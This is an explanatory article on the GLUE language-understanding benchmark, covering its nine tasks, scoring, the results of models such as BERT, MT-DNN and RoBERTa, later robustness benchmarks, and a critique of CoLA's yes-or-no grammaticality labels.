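# The GLUE benchmark and its assumptions about linguistic rules

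## What GLUE is and how it scores a model

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark for computer models that process English text. It consists of nine tasks, a website that grades a model's answers and ranks the model against others, and a diagnostic set of about 1,100 examples that do not affect the rank. Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh, Julian Michael, Felix Hill, Omer Levy and Samuel Bowman, of New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind, released it in 2018. They and two others released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019.

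*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) begins with the criticism that most models that handled whole sentences at the time served only one task each and did badly on text unlike their training data. A team that wanted to sort movie reviews trained a model on reviews, and a team that wanted to find duplicate questions built a different one. Anyone who reads English can do both jobs without starting over. Bowman's slides for a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, describe the goal as a network that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task".

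### Earlier tests of general models

Conneau and Kiela (2018), two researchers at Facebook, had already tried to measure this sort of generality with *SentEval*, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors. A sentence vector is a list of numbers, the same length for every sentence, that a model computes once and that ideally holds whatever a later task might need. For most of its tasks, SentEval trains a small classifier on the vectors and leaves the model unchanged. When the task is to judge how two sentences relate, the model computes a vector for each separately, so neither vector depends on the other sentence. The classifier then receives the two vectors, *u* and *v*, their absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and their element-by-element product *u* ∗ *v*.

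Wang and colleagues objected to that feature. By then the best systems for translation, question answering and inference connected the words of one text to the words of the other, and SentEval did not allow this. The choice of tasks was also a problem. Many were close to sentiment analysis, and others were nearly solved. A purpose-built model already scored 96.1% on TREC, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. Conneau and Kiela also reported that purpose-built models still beat the general vectors on most of the tasks.

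*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a rival benchmark in June 2018. It took ten tasks, among them translation, summarization and writing database queries, and recast each as a question about a passage ("What is the translation from English to German?"). One network had to learn all ten without any task-specific parts. The score was the sum of ten metrics, each from 0 to 100, and the paper's best jointly trained network reached 571.7 out of 1,000. Compared with training the same network on each task alone, joint training more than doubled the score for relation extraction (15.6 to 34.7) but nearly halved the score for translation (25.5 to 13.7).

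Wang and colleagues considered McCann and colleagues' decaNLP benchmark more ambitious than GLUE but less immediately practical. They also wrote that decaNLP lacked a leaderboard, although McCann and colleagues announce one in their paper. Most GLUE tasks keep the form that researchers already used, and a model may have a separate output layer for each task.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and multi-task training

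Many of the models that later did well on GLUE learned in two stages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the first stage pretraining. In this stage, a model learns about language and the world by predicting words across a very large amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the words in it serve as the right answers. In one of their examples, the model has to predict the word "enormous" in a sentence about a room that wasn't just big. A model that gets this right has learned something about how the two adjectives compare.

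*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known model of this type from GLUE's first year. The model learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides.

After pretraining comes fine-tuning, in which a researcher adds a small classifier to the pretrained model and continues training on the labeled examples of one task. For a GLUE task, BERT's only new parameters are a grid of *K* × *H* weights, where *K* is the number of labels and *H* is the length of the vector that the model produces for its input. Jurafsky and Martin give that length as 768 for the original model, and its size as about 100 million parameters. A task with three labels therefore adds 2,304 parameters to the roughly 100 million. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, going through the task's training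 examples three times. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times and kept the run that did best on the development set (labeled examples that a team holds back from training and uses to choose between settings).

Multi-task training means training one model on several tasks at once. Wang and colleagues did this for some of their baselines, the reference scores published with the benchmark. One shared encoder processed the sentences, and a separate small classifier for each task produced the answers. At every training step, they drew a task with probability proportional to its number of training examples. By the counts in the table below, the two largest tasks would take up about four steps in five and the smallest about one step in 1,500. To compensate, they weighted each task's error inversely to its size.

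### The nine tasks

| Task | Input | Label | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Text source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single sentence** | | | | | | |
| CoLA | one sentence | acceptable or not | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | linguistics books and articles |
| SST-2 | one sentence | positive or negative | 67,349 | 1,821 | accuracy | movie reviews |
| **Similarity and paraphrase** | | | | | | |
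| MRPC | two sentences | same meaning or not | 3,668 | 1,725 | accuracy, F1 | online news |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity from 0 to 5 | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | headlines, captions, inference data |
| QQP | two questions | same meaning or not | 363,846 | 390,965 | accuracy, F1 | the website Quora |
| **Inference** | | | | | | |
| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 392,702 | 9,796 matched, 9,847 mismatched | accuracy on each test set | ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports |
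| QNLI | question and sentence | contains the answer or not | 104,743 | 5,463 | accuracy | Wikipedia |
| RTE | premise and hypothesis | entailment or not | 2,490 | 3,000 | accuracy | news, Wikipedia |
| WNLI | text with a pronoun, and a sentence with the pronoun filled in | entailment or not | 635 | 146 | accuracy | fiction books (test set) |

The counts come from the copy that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes. The GLUE paper rounds its counts and lists 7,000 training pairs for STS-B, while the distributed file has 5,749. The paper's figure may include the 1,500 development pairs, which would bring the total to 7,249.

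In the single-sentence group, an invented CoLA item might be "The plumber arrived the kitchen", with the label "unacceptable". In the similarity and paraphrase group, an invented pair might be "High winds stopped the ferry this morning" and "The ferry did not run this morning because of strong winds". This pair would have the label "same meaning" in MRPC and would score close to 5 on the STS-B scale.

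The inference tasks are about entailment. One sentence entails another if its truth makes the other true or, in a looser sense, leads a reader to infer it. Suppose the premise is "Two nurses missed the last bus". The hypothesis "Someone missed a bus" is labeled "entailment", and "Both nurses caught the last bus" is labeled "contradiction". "The nurses walked home" is labeled "neutral", since they may have called a taxi. This format is called natural language inference, or NLI. MNLI uses all three labels, while RTE merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment".

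Accuracy is the share of right answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of pairs marked as paraphrases that really are, and recall, the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. Pearson correlation measures how closely the model's similarity scores track the human ones, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. Matthews correlation, the metric for CoLA, runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0 even when one class is larger than the other. It is multiplied by 100 in GLUE's published results so that it can appear beside the percentages. MNLI has a matched test set, from the same genres as the training data, and a mismatched one, from different genres.

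### Submitting a model

Wang and colleagues based all nine datasets on existing ones, reasoning that researchers had in effect already agreed that these were challenging and interesting. They rewrote some of them to fit the format.

GLUE is open to any model that can take a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a label or a number. Bowman notes that no task involves generating text or producing a structured analysis of a sentence. A team trains its model however it likes, runs it on the test examples and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which grades them. The test labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been public. The other five tasks lack that protection, so the site depends more on submitters' honesty for those tasks.

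Each user is limited to two submissions a day because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Someone who uploaded a thousand slightly different versions and kept the best would end up fitting the model to the test set.

The site shows a score for each task and ranks models by an overall score, which is the macro-average (the plain mean) of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, its score is their mean. All tasks count equally regardless of size, so WNLI, with 146 test examples, has the same weight as QQP, with 390,965.

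### Rules, constructions, shortcuts and guidelines

A high score may not mean that a model has learned the rules of English. A rule here is a general pattern with variables that applies to every item of a category, whatever the item's frequency, meaning or context. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, illustrate the idea with two made-up words. Someone who is told that "simony" is a color and a "blurk" is a countable thing can immediately form and understand "a simony blurk". The pattern applies to any color word and any countable noun, including new ones.

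A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a function. It can be as small as a single word or as large as a sentence pattern with open slots, and the restrictions on those slots go beyond grammatical category. Weissweiler and colleagues give the example of "X is the new Y". People can coin "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" doesn't work, even though it is grammatical, because X has to play the cultural role that Y used to play and orange has not replaced oil in any such role. On their view, a language is a vast network of such pairings, and rule-like patterns are a limiting case. This view conflicts with most generative grammar since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1950s, in which rules produce the sentences of a language.

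A shortcut is a surface cue that gives the right label on a particular dataset without requiring the ability the task was designed to test. For instance, deleting words from a sentence often leaves a sentence that follows from the original, as "She bought a bicycle" follows from "She bought a red bicycle". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is the premise with words removed will do well on pairs like that. It will fail on "She never bought a red bicycle" and "She never bought a bicycle", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Wang and colleagues found signs of this error in some of their baselines.

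Finally, an annotation guideline is an instruction to the people who label the data. Organizers could tell annotators to read "red X" as "an X that is red", for any X. Weissweiler and colleagues grant that people can do this when asked, even though they know that red hair is closer to orange. The labels would be very regular, and a model could learn to reproduce them, but the regularity would come from the instruction, so it would be poor evidence of a rule of English.

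Assumptions about linguistic rules enter GLUE through CoLA, the four inference tasks and the diagnostic set. Weissweiler and colleagues write that rule-based tasks made up more than half of the benchmark. They include semantic parsing (translating sentences into logical formulas) among such tasks, but GLUE does not contain it, so only CoLA and the inference tasks can support the claim. These make up five of GLUE's nine tasks only if we count QNLI and WNLI, which began as question answering and pronoun resolution.

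## How "general, flexible and robust" became nine tasks and an average

Wang and colleagues open their paper by saying that human understanding of language is "general, flexible, and robust" because people can interpret and respond to many kinds of utterance in many contexts. They don't define the three adjectives separately, so matching them to parts of the benchmark takes some interpretation, but each has a fairly clear counterpart in the design.

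### The adjectives as design choices

"General" came to mean varied tasks and genres. A model that had learned only to detect sentiment would do well on SST-2 but poorly on the other tasks.

The format limits this variety. Wang and colleagues' description of human ability includes responding to utterances, but a GLUE model only returns a label or a number. Bowman lists the absence of text generation and structured analysis under "Non-Limitations", arguing that these problems are mostly separate from understanding. That seems right for structured analysis, since most fluent readers can't draw a syntax tree. It is less convincing for generation, because people ordinarily show that they have understood something partly by replying sensibly. Bowman does count the restriction to English as a limitation, and Wang and colleagues add that the data does not cover every dialect of English.

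The GLUE paper describes the tasks as a diverse sample of what researchers in applied sentence-level understanding were studying at the time. This is a more modest claim than the benchmark's name suggests. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues later objected that no fixed set of datasets can represent general ability.

"Flexible" came to mean learning a task from little data with the help of other tasks. Wang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with small training sets, such as RTE. A model that has learned about inference from MNLI should not need many more examples to do RTE.

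People are flexible in a stronger sense. Someone who hears "tell me whether these two questions mean the same thing" can start at once. Bowman stated a similar goal for models, that they should need only enough training data to define the possible outputs. A few examples per label would do that, but even the smallest GLUE task supplies hundreds. He later considered restricting the training sets, which he thought would probably encourage better models but might not match the setting that researchers care about.

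"Robust" came to mean doing well on test text from a different source than the training text. MNLI is the clearest case because it has a separate score for genres absent from its training data. CoLA's test set also includes some sentences from books and articles outside its training data, but GLUE scores them together with the rest, which could hide much worse performance on them.

Models scored about as well on MNLI's unfamiliar genres as on its familiar ones. Wang and colleagues' best baseline got 74.1% on the matched test set, which uses the familiar genres, and 74.5% on the mismatched one. *BERT* reports 86.7% and 85.9%. These figures are limited evidence of robustness because both test sets belong to the same crowdsourced collection, so a model that exploits some habit of the people who wrote it can do so in both. The HANS test set, in which relying on shared words leads to the wrong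 answer, later exposed a shortcut of this kind in models trained on MNLI. The genre split also doesn't test the effect of misspellings, rewordings and irrelevant additions, which human readers mostly handle without difficulty.

### Training tasks separately or together

GLUE's rules let a team train nine unrelated models and submit their answers together. In the 2018 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues expected that competitive results on the tasks with little data would require sharing between tasks. The February 2019 version limits the prediction to separate models "with no pretraining". By then, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT had both done well on GLUE with a separately fine-tuned copy for each task.

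The two versions also describe the paper's experiments differently. According to the 2018 abstract, methods that share knowledge "do not immediately give substantial improvements" over a separate model per task. The 2019 abstract reports that training on all the tasks together works better, and emphasizes how low even the best score was.

The baselines mentioned in both abstracts are built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Wang and colleagues tried it with and without attention, which connects the words of one sentence in a pair to the words of the other. They tested each version with fixed word vectors alone, with ELMo in their place, and with CoVe added to them. ELMo and CoVe are pretrained models whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues trained each of the six resulting designs separately on each task and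 then jointly across tasks.

In the 2018 version, joint training raised the average for four of the six designs and lowered it for two. The best joint model scored 69.0, and the best set of separate models scored 66.2. The conclusion of that version already states that joint training did better overall, so its abstract did not match its results. In the 2019 version, the best scores are 70.0 and 66.5, a slightly wider gap.

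This comparison put separate training at a disadvantage. To keep the two conditions alike, Wang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each task, as someone entering nine separate models would have done. They warn that their separate models fall short of the best known results for each task.

The table below compares the two best baselines, both with attention and ELMo, with two later models, MT-DNN and the larger version of BERT. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, built MT-DNN at Microsoft by training BERT further on all the GLUE tasks at once. The table lists the tasks from the smallest training set to the largest and gives the mean where a task has two metrics or two test sets.

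| Task | Training examples | BiLSTM, separate | BiLSTM, joint | BERT, separate | MT-DNN, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 635 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 87.35 | 89.65 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 54.0 | 73.25 | 87.05 | 89.15 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
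| QQP | 363,846 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 81.15 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 86.3 | 86.35 |
| **Average** | | **66.5** | **70.0** | **80.5** | **82.7** |

The BiLSTM results partly fit the prediction. Joint training helped on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, which all have little data, and lowered scores by about two and a half points on each of the two largest tasks. But the score on CoLA, which is also small, fell slightly. No model learned anything on WNLI, where always answering "not entailment" gives 65.1%. Joint training raised the RTE score from 50.4% to 58.9%, but random guessing would get about 50%.

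The gain on RTE was not dependable either. In the 2018 version, the six designs scored between 50.1% and 53.5% on RTE when trained separately, and between 38.3% and 61.7% when trained jointly. For some designs, joint training lowered scores to well below chance on the kind of task it was supposed to help.

BERT's separate copies then beat all of these joint models, on small tasks as well as large ones. This contradicts the 2018 wording of the prediction but not the 2019 wording. The prediction was about sharing knowledge between tasks, and BERT's copies share nothing during fine-tuning. They do share knowledge in a sense, because they all start from the same pretrained parameters, but that knowledge comes from predicting words in unlabeled text.

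The larger version of BERT, with about 340 million parameters, did better on every task than the smaller one, with about 110 million. Devlin and colleagues found the advantage especially clear where training data was scarce, which goes against the intuition that a bigger model needs more labeled data. The score rose from 52.1 to 60.5 on CoLA and from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE.

Sharing between tasks could still help after pretraining. GPT got only 56.0% on RTE. Phang, Févry and Bowman raised this to 69.1% by first training GPT on other labeled data, a method they called STILTs. MT-DNN tested the same idea more fully.

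Like the joint baselines, Liu and colleagues' model combines a shared encoder, BERT, with a separate output layer for each task. They split the training data for all the tasks into small batches, shuffled the batches together and updated the shared layers on each one in turn. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each task.

MT-DNN's gain over BERT was very uneven across tasks. Its RTE score was 11.3 points higher, while its MNLI score barely changed. Each task counts for a ninth of the average, so RTE alone accounts for about 1.3 points of the 2.2-point gain in the average.

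MT-DNN also has more elaborate output layers than BERT, which could explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a version with the new output layers but without the shared training. On RTE's development set, BERT scored 71.1%, this version 72.0% and the full MT-DNN 83.4%. So nearly all the improvement on RTE came from the shared training.

With shared training alone, MT-DNN scored 58.9 on CoLA, below BERT's 60.5, and it reached 62.5 only after a final step of fine-tuning on CoLA's own examples. Liu and colleagues explain that CoLA is unlike every other task in GLUE, so it has little to gain from them. If so, deciding whether a sentence is acceptable and deciding what follows from it rely on less shared knowledge than the word "general" implies, at least in this model.

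Liu and colleagues also tested something close to the "flexible" ideal. They trained on only 549 of the 549,367 pairs in SNLI, an inference dataset from outside GLUE, and MT-DNN reached 82.1% accuracy against BERT's 52.5%. On SciTail, where the task is to judge whether a sentence from the web supports a scientific statement, MT-DNN reached 81.9% with 23 examples, against 51.2% for BERT. These results are striking, but MT-DNN had already trained on the hundreds of thousands of inference pairs in MNLI. Applying a familiar task to new sentences from SNLI is easier than what a person does when learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

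*RoBERTa* (2019) complicated the case for sharing again, because more unlabeled text helped RTE, the smallest ordinary inference task, more than sharing had. RoBERTa has the same architecture as the larger BERT and also learns by predicting hidden words, but it was pretrained for longer and on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 13. Fine-tuned on RTE without examples from any other task, it scored 86.6% on the development set, compared with 83.4% for MT-DNN.

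In July 2019 RoBERTa took first place on the leaderboard with a score of 88.5, ahead of a combination of several MT-DNN models at 87.6. The RoBERTa team stressed that the entry used only single-task fine-tuning, but for RTE, STS-B and MRPC, three of the tasks with the least data, they started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. They were still sharing knowledge between tasks, but one after the other instead of all at once. Wang and colleagues were right that some kind of transfer would help with small datasets, but most of that transfer came from unlabeled text.

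### What the average depends on

The overall score is simple to compute. For the best joint baseline, MRPC has an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4, so its task score is 81.2. QQP's 84.3 and 63.1 give 73.7, STS-B's two correlations of 74.2 and 72.3 give 73.25, and MNLI's two accuracies of 74.1 and 74.5 give 74.3. With the five tasks that have a single metric, the sum is

33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1 = 630.25,

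and 630.25 / 9 ≈ 70.0.

These numbers are in different units. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on CoLA and about 50 on RTE, and always picking the more common label scores 65.1 on WNLI. Models' scores can therefore vary much more on CoLA than on the other two, and a task with more variation has more influence on the ranking, even though all nine have equal weight in the average.

Two of Wang and colleagues' baselines show how much this can matter. One is the separately trained BiLSTM with ELMo and no attention, and the other is GenSen, an existing model that turns each sentence into a fixed vector. The BiLSTM averages 66.4 across all nine tasks and GenSen 66.2. Without CoLA, GenSen leads by about 73.5 to 70.4. The BiLSTM scored 35.0 on CoLA and GenSen 7.7, and a ninth of that difference is 3 points, enough to outweigh GenSen's advantage on the other eight tasks.

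Which model is more general depends on whether judging acceptability belongs in a test of language understanding and, if it does, whether it should count for exactly one ninth of the score. Reasonable people could disagree about both, and we can't settle the disagreement with the data.

WNLI also has an odd influence on the overall score because it has only 146 test items. Each one moves the score by 100 / (9 × 146), or about 0.076 points. One of the 19,643 items in MNLI's two test sets moves it by about 0.0006 points, so a WNLI item counts for roughly 135 times as much. When RoBERTa took first place, it scored 88.5 and the next model, XLNet, scored 88.4. Three more wrong answers on WNLI would have put RoBERTa behind XLNet.

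Weighting the tasks by size instead of equally would not be an improvement. QQP has about 92% of all the test examples, so the score would mostly measure how well a model spots duplicate questions on Quora, and the other eight tasks would have little effect.

Some researchers left WNLI out. *BERT* calls the dataset problematic and gives an average of 82.1 without it, although the official score was 80.5. The published scores average 82.1 if MNLI's two test sets are also counted as separate tasks and only one metric is used for each of the others. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) also omits WNLI and some of the metrics, and warns that its average is not comparable with the leaderboard's. As a result, GPT's average is 72.8 on the leaderboard, 75.1 in one paper and 75.2 in the other.

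The choice also affects comparisons between models. BERT's official lead over GPT was 7.7 points. On WNLI, BERT scored 65.1%, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, and GPT scored 53.4%. That gap accounts for about 1.3 points of BERT's overall lead, although neither model had shown any ability on the task.

Teams could also raise their average by changing the form of a task. QNLI requires a yes-or-no answer about one question and one sentence at a time. Liu and colleagues instead compared candidate sentences for the same question and picked the most likely one. On an early version of the development set, this change and the new output layer raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.1% before any sharing between tasks. *RoBERTa* notes that the method makes the task much simpler, but uses it for the leaderboard entry because other recent entries had. The same entry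 also uses a special procedure for WNLI. Wang and colleagues had hoped to keep task-specific parts to a minimum, but teams had an incentive to add them when leaderboard margins were a tenth of a point.

### Later tests of robustness

GLUE's test of unfamiliar genres had lowered scores by a point or less. Researchers who wanted a harder test tried altering GLUE's own sentences. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five of the tasks (SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI). The resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test items but no training data, so models train on the ordinary GLUE examples and are tested on the altered ones.

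About half of the items change individual words. One method finds the words that matter most to a model's answer and misspells them, so that "foolish" may become "fo01ish". Others substitute near-synonyms. Another third of the items alter whole sentences, by paraphrasing them or adding something irrelevant. In one QNLI example, adding a random web address after the question changed the model's answer. The remaining items come from tests that people wrote by hand or from templates to test skills such as handling negation and numbers.

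The main difficulty was fooling the model without changing the right answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues generated alterations against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. They kept an alteration only if it fooled all three, and threw out word-level items in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five people then labeled each item, and at least four had to agree on the original label. Only around 10% of the generated items passed. The rest had changed the meaning or confused the human readers too, so a benchmark without this check would have counted many answers as errors when they were not clearly wrong.

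ELECTRA, a pretrained model, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary versions of the tasks but only 41.69 on AdvGLUE. It was not one of the three models used to select the AdvGLUE items, so the weakness was not limited to those three. But because the items were chosen for fooling similar models, the score is near the worst case and does not mean that ELECTRA would fail on more than half of the misspelled sentences people actually write.

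Wang, Xu and colleagues left CoLA out of AdvGLUE because they found no well-defined way to attack it automatically. A typo in a film review usually doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but it may make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. AdvGLUE tests robustness with changes that shouldn't affect the correct label, and it is hard to say in advance which changes will leave a sentence's grammaticality unaffected.

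*GLUE-X* (2022) stays closer to the original idea of testing models on unfamiliar text. It builds a leaderboard from publicly available datasets to measure how well models generalize beyond the kind of data they learned from. For example, a sentiment model might be trained on film reviews and tested on phone reviews. Because the sentences don't have to be altered, the results are a better guide to ordinary use than AdvGLUE's, though they are less useful for judging what a determined attacker could achieve.

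By 2026, leading models no longer needed thousands of labeled examples to do tasks like GLUE's, and some researchers had turned to another aspect of robustness. A fine-tuned BERT classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same sentence, but a chatbot may not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures this consistency. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a test of reliability.

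Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The main score counts a family as solved only if the model gets all four variants right on repeated attempts. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks that tested either repeated runs (Barres and colleagues, 2025) or close variants (Luo and colleagues, 2026), and say they know of none that had combined the two for basic tasks with text and images.

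They tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. GLUE accepts a single set of predictions, so it would not measure this gap.

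As with AdvGLUE, the selection of items affects the scores. A starting prompt qualified only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. They also don't mainly measure language ability. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

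## Grammaticality as a yes-or-no label

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is the only GLUE task about whether a sentence is possible English. It fits awkwardly with the rest of the benchmark, and dropping it from the average can reverse the order of two models. Linguists also dispute its assumption that every sentence can be labeled either acceptable or unacceptable.

### How CoLA was made

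Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications. The largest source, an undergraduate syntax textbook by Kim and Sells, supplied 1,965 of them.

Linguistics publications are a good source of ungrammatical sentences, which native speakers rarely write on purpose. To argue for a rule, a linguist typically prints a sentence that obeys it near a similar one that breaks it, and marks the second with an asterisk. Warstadt and colleagues used these marks as labels, which saved them most of the annotation work. About 70% of the sentences in their dataset are labeled acceptable.

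Some of the examples were edited by hand. "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily" because "unscrews" was too rare for the models of the time. An example with a word in parentheses, such as "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast", became two sentences with opposite labels.

Seventeen of the publications supplied the in-domain part, which contains all 8,551 training sentences, 527 development sentences and 530 test sentences. The other six supplied the out-of-domain part, which contains 516 development sentences and 533 test sentences. A model that had learned only the patterns of particular books should do worse on the out-of-domain part.

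Warstadt and colleagues did not keep every sentence with an asterisk. Their own examples show where they drew the line:

| Example | Problem | In CoLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryann should leaving. | wrong verb form | yes |
| What did Bill buy potatoes and? | "what" comes from inside an "and" phrase | yes |
| Kim persuaded it to rain. | the verb needs an object that can be persuaded | yes |
| Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | falls don't take an hour | no |
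| He loves John. | can't mean that John loves himself | no |
| Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | breaks a rule taught in school | no |
| This train is arrivable. | "arrivable" isn't a word | no |

### Grammaticality and acceptability

Linguists call a sentence "grammatical" if the rules of a theory allow it and "acceptable" if native speakers judge it to be possible. A sentence can be one without being the other. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" breaks no rule in most theories, but hardly anyone accepts it on first reading. Many people wouldn't notice that "The list of names are on the desk" breaks the rule of agreement.

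Warstadt and colleagues explain the distinction between grammaticality and acceptability in a footnote but then use both words for the same labels. Their abstract describes the sentences as "labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical", and a page later they call these "expert acceptability labels". The asterisk that linguists use to mark sentences is already ambiguous. *Data convergence in syntactic theory* (Juzek and Häussler, 2020) points out that linguists put it on sentences that are both ungrammatical and unacceptable, on grammatical sentences that are unacceptable, and on acceptable sentences that are ungrammatical.

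The exclusions make CoLA closer to a test of grammaticality. Most people would probably say that "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" sounds wrong, so a pure test of acceptability would include it. CoLA leaves it out because the oddness comes from knowledge about ladders. The corpus therefore includes speakers' judgments only where a linguist would attribute them to grammar.

The computational linguist Jey Han Lau and colleagues had already argued that acceptability comes in degrees. Warstadt and colleagues answered that yes-or-no labels were good enough for published examples, since linguists generally design these to be clear cases. They added that the dominant theories also make yes-or-no predictions, so researchers can use these labels to compare a model with theories as well as with speakers. Fewer than 3% of the sentences had an in-between mark in the original publication. Warstadt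 and colleagues dropped those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "*?" as unacceptable.

That low percentage is decent evidence of how linguists mark their examples, but weaker evidence of how the sentences sound to other people, because an author illustrating a rule has a reason to label a sentence either grammatical or ungrammatical.

### Checking the labels against people

To find out, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, to judge 200 of the sentences. On average, a student agreed with CoLA's label 86.1% of the time. The majority of the five agreed with it 87% of the time, so about one label in eight contradicted what most of the students thought. (The paper's results table gives the majority's agreement as 87% for one half of the sentences and 91% for the other. That would average 89%, and the true figure may be closer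 to one in nine.)

Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of the disagreement to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. The students agreed with each other more than with the books. Each student matched the majority on 93% of the sentences, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each student's own vote counts toward the majority.

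Linguists have done better in other comparisons. Häussler and Juzek describe a 2013 study in which Sprouse and colleagues took pairs of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and had the public rate them. The ratings matched the authors' marks more than 95% of the time. But a pair counted as a match whenever the marked sentence got a lower rating than its unmarked partner. If people gave the marked sentence 5 out of 7 and its partner 6, the pair would match, even though most of them evidently found the marked sentence fine. Häussler and Juzek criticized this comparison, and their own data contain many cases where the public and the authors disagree.

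CoLA's yes-or-no labels require a sentence marked unacceptable to be bad on its own, not just worse than another sentence. The 95% figure does not show that the marked sentences meet this requirement.

### The Matthews correlation

A model that always answers "acceptable" gets about 70% of CoLA right. The Matthews correlation gives it no credit for this. Let TP be the number of acceptable sentences that the model accepts and TN the number of unacceptable ones that it rejects. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences that it wrongly accepts, and FN the number of acceptable ones that it wrongly rejects. Then

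MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 sentences are acceptable, and a model gets 650 of these right along with 150 of the 300 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. With TP = 650, TN = 150, FP = 150 and FN = 50, its correlation is

(650 × 150 − 150 × 50) / √(800 × 700 × 300 × 200) = 90,000 / 183,303 ≈ 0.49.

The score is low because the model misses half of the bad sentences. A model that labeled 80% of the good sentences and 80% of the bad ones correctly would have the same accuracy but a higher correlation, about 0.57.

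Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, object to using this measure on language models. The formula needs yes-or-no answers, but a language model gives each sentence a probability, so someone has to choose a cutoff and defend it. Accuracy also ignores how clearly a model separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one example, two models both get 100% accuracy on sets of sentences with pronouns, although one separates the sentences much better. Niu and Penn prefer the point-biserial correlation, which compares a two-way label directly with a continuous score and gives the two models 0.25 and 0.73.

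Choosing a cutoff is less of a problem for GLUE's own results, since a fine-tuned classifier learns its cutoff from the training labels. It matters more when researchers try to measure the grammatical knowledge of a model without such training. The point-biserial correlation also uses yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't help if the labels themselves are the problem.

### From 34 to about 70

The best model in the CoLA paper scored 0.341 on the in-domain test sentences and 0.281 on the out-of-domain ones, or 34.1 and 28.1 on GLUE's scale. BERT and MT-DNN soon passed 60, and in November 2020 Niu and Penn reported that recent fine-tuned systems scored roughly 70. The five students averaged 69.7, and their majority judgment scored 71.3.

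By this measure the models had caught up with people, but the comparison is inexact because the students judged 200 development sentences without any training on CoLA's labels, while the models judged the test sentences after training on thousands of labeled ones. A model that scored well above 71 would match the textbooks' judgments more closely than most linguistics students do, but it might have learned patterns specific to the textbooks, including their mistakes.

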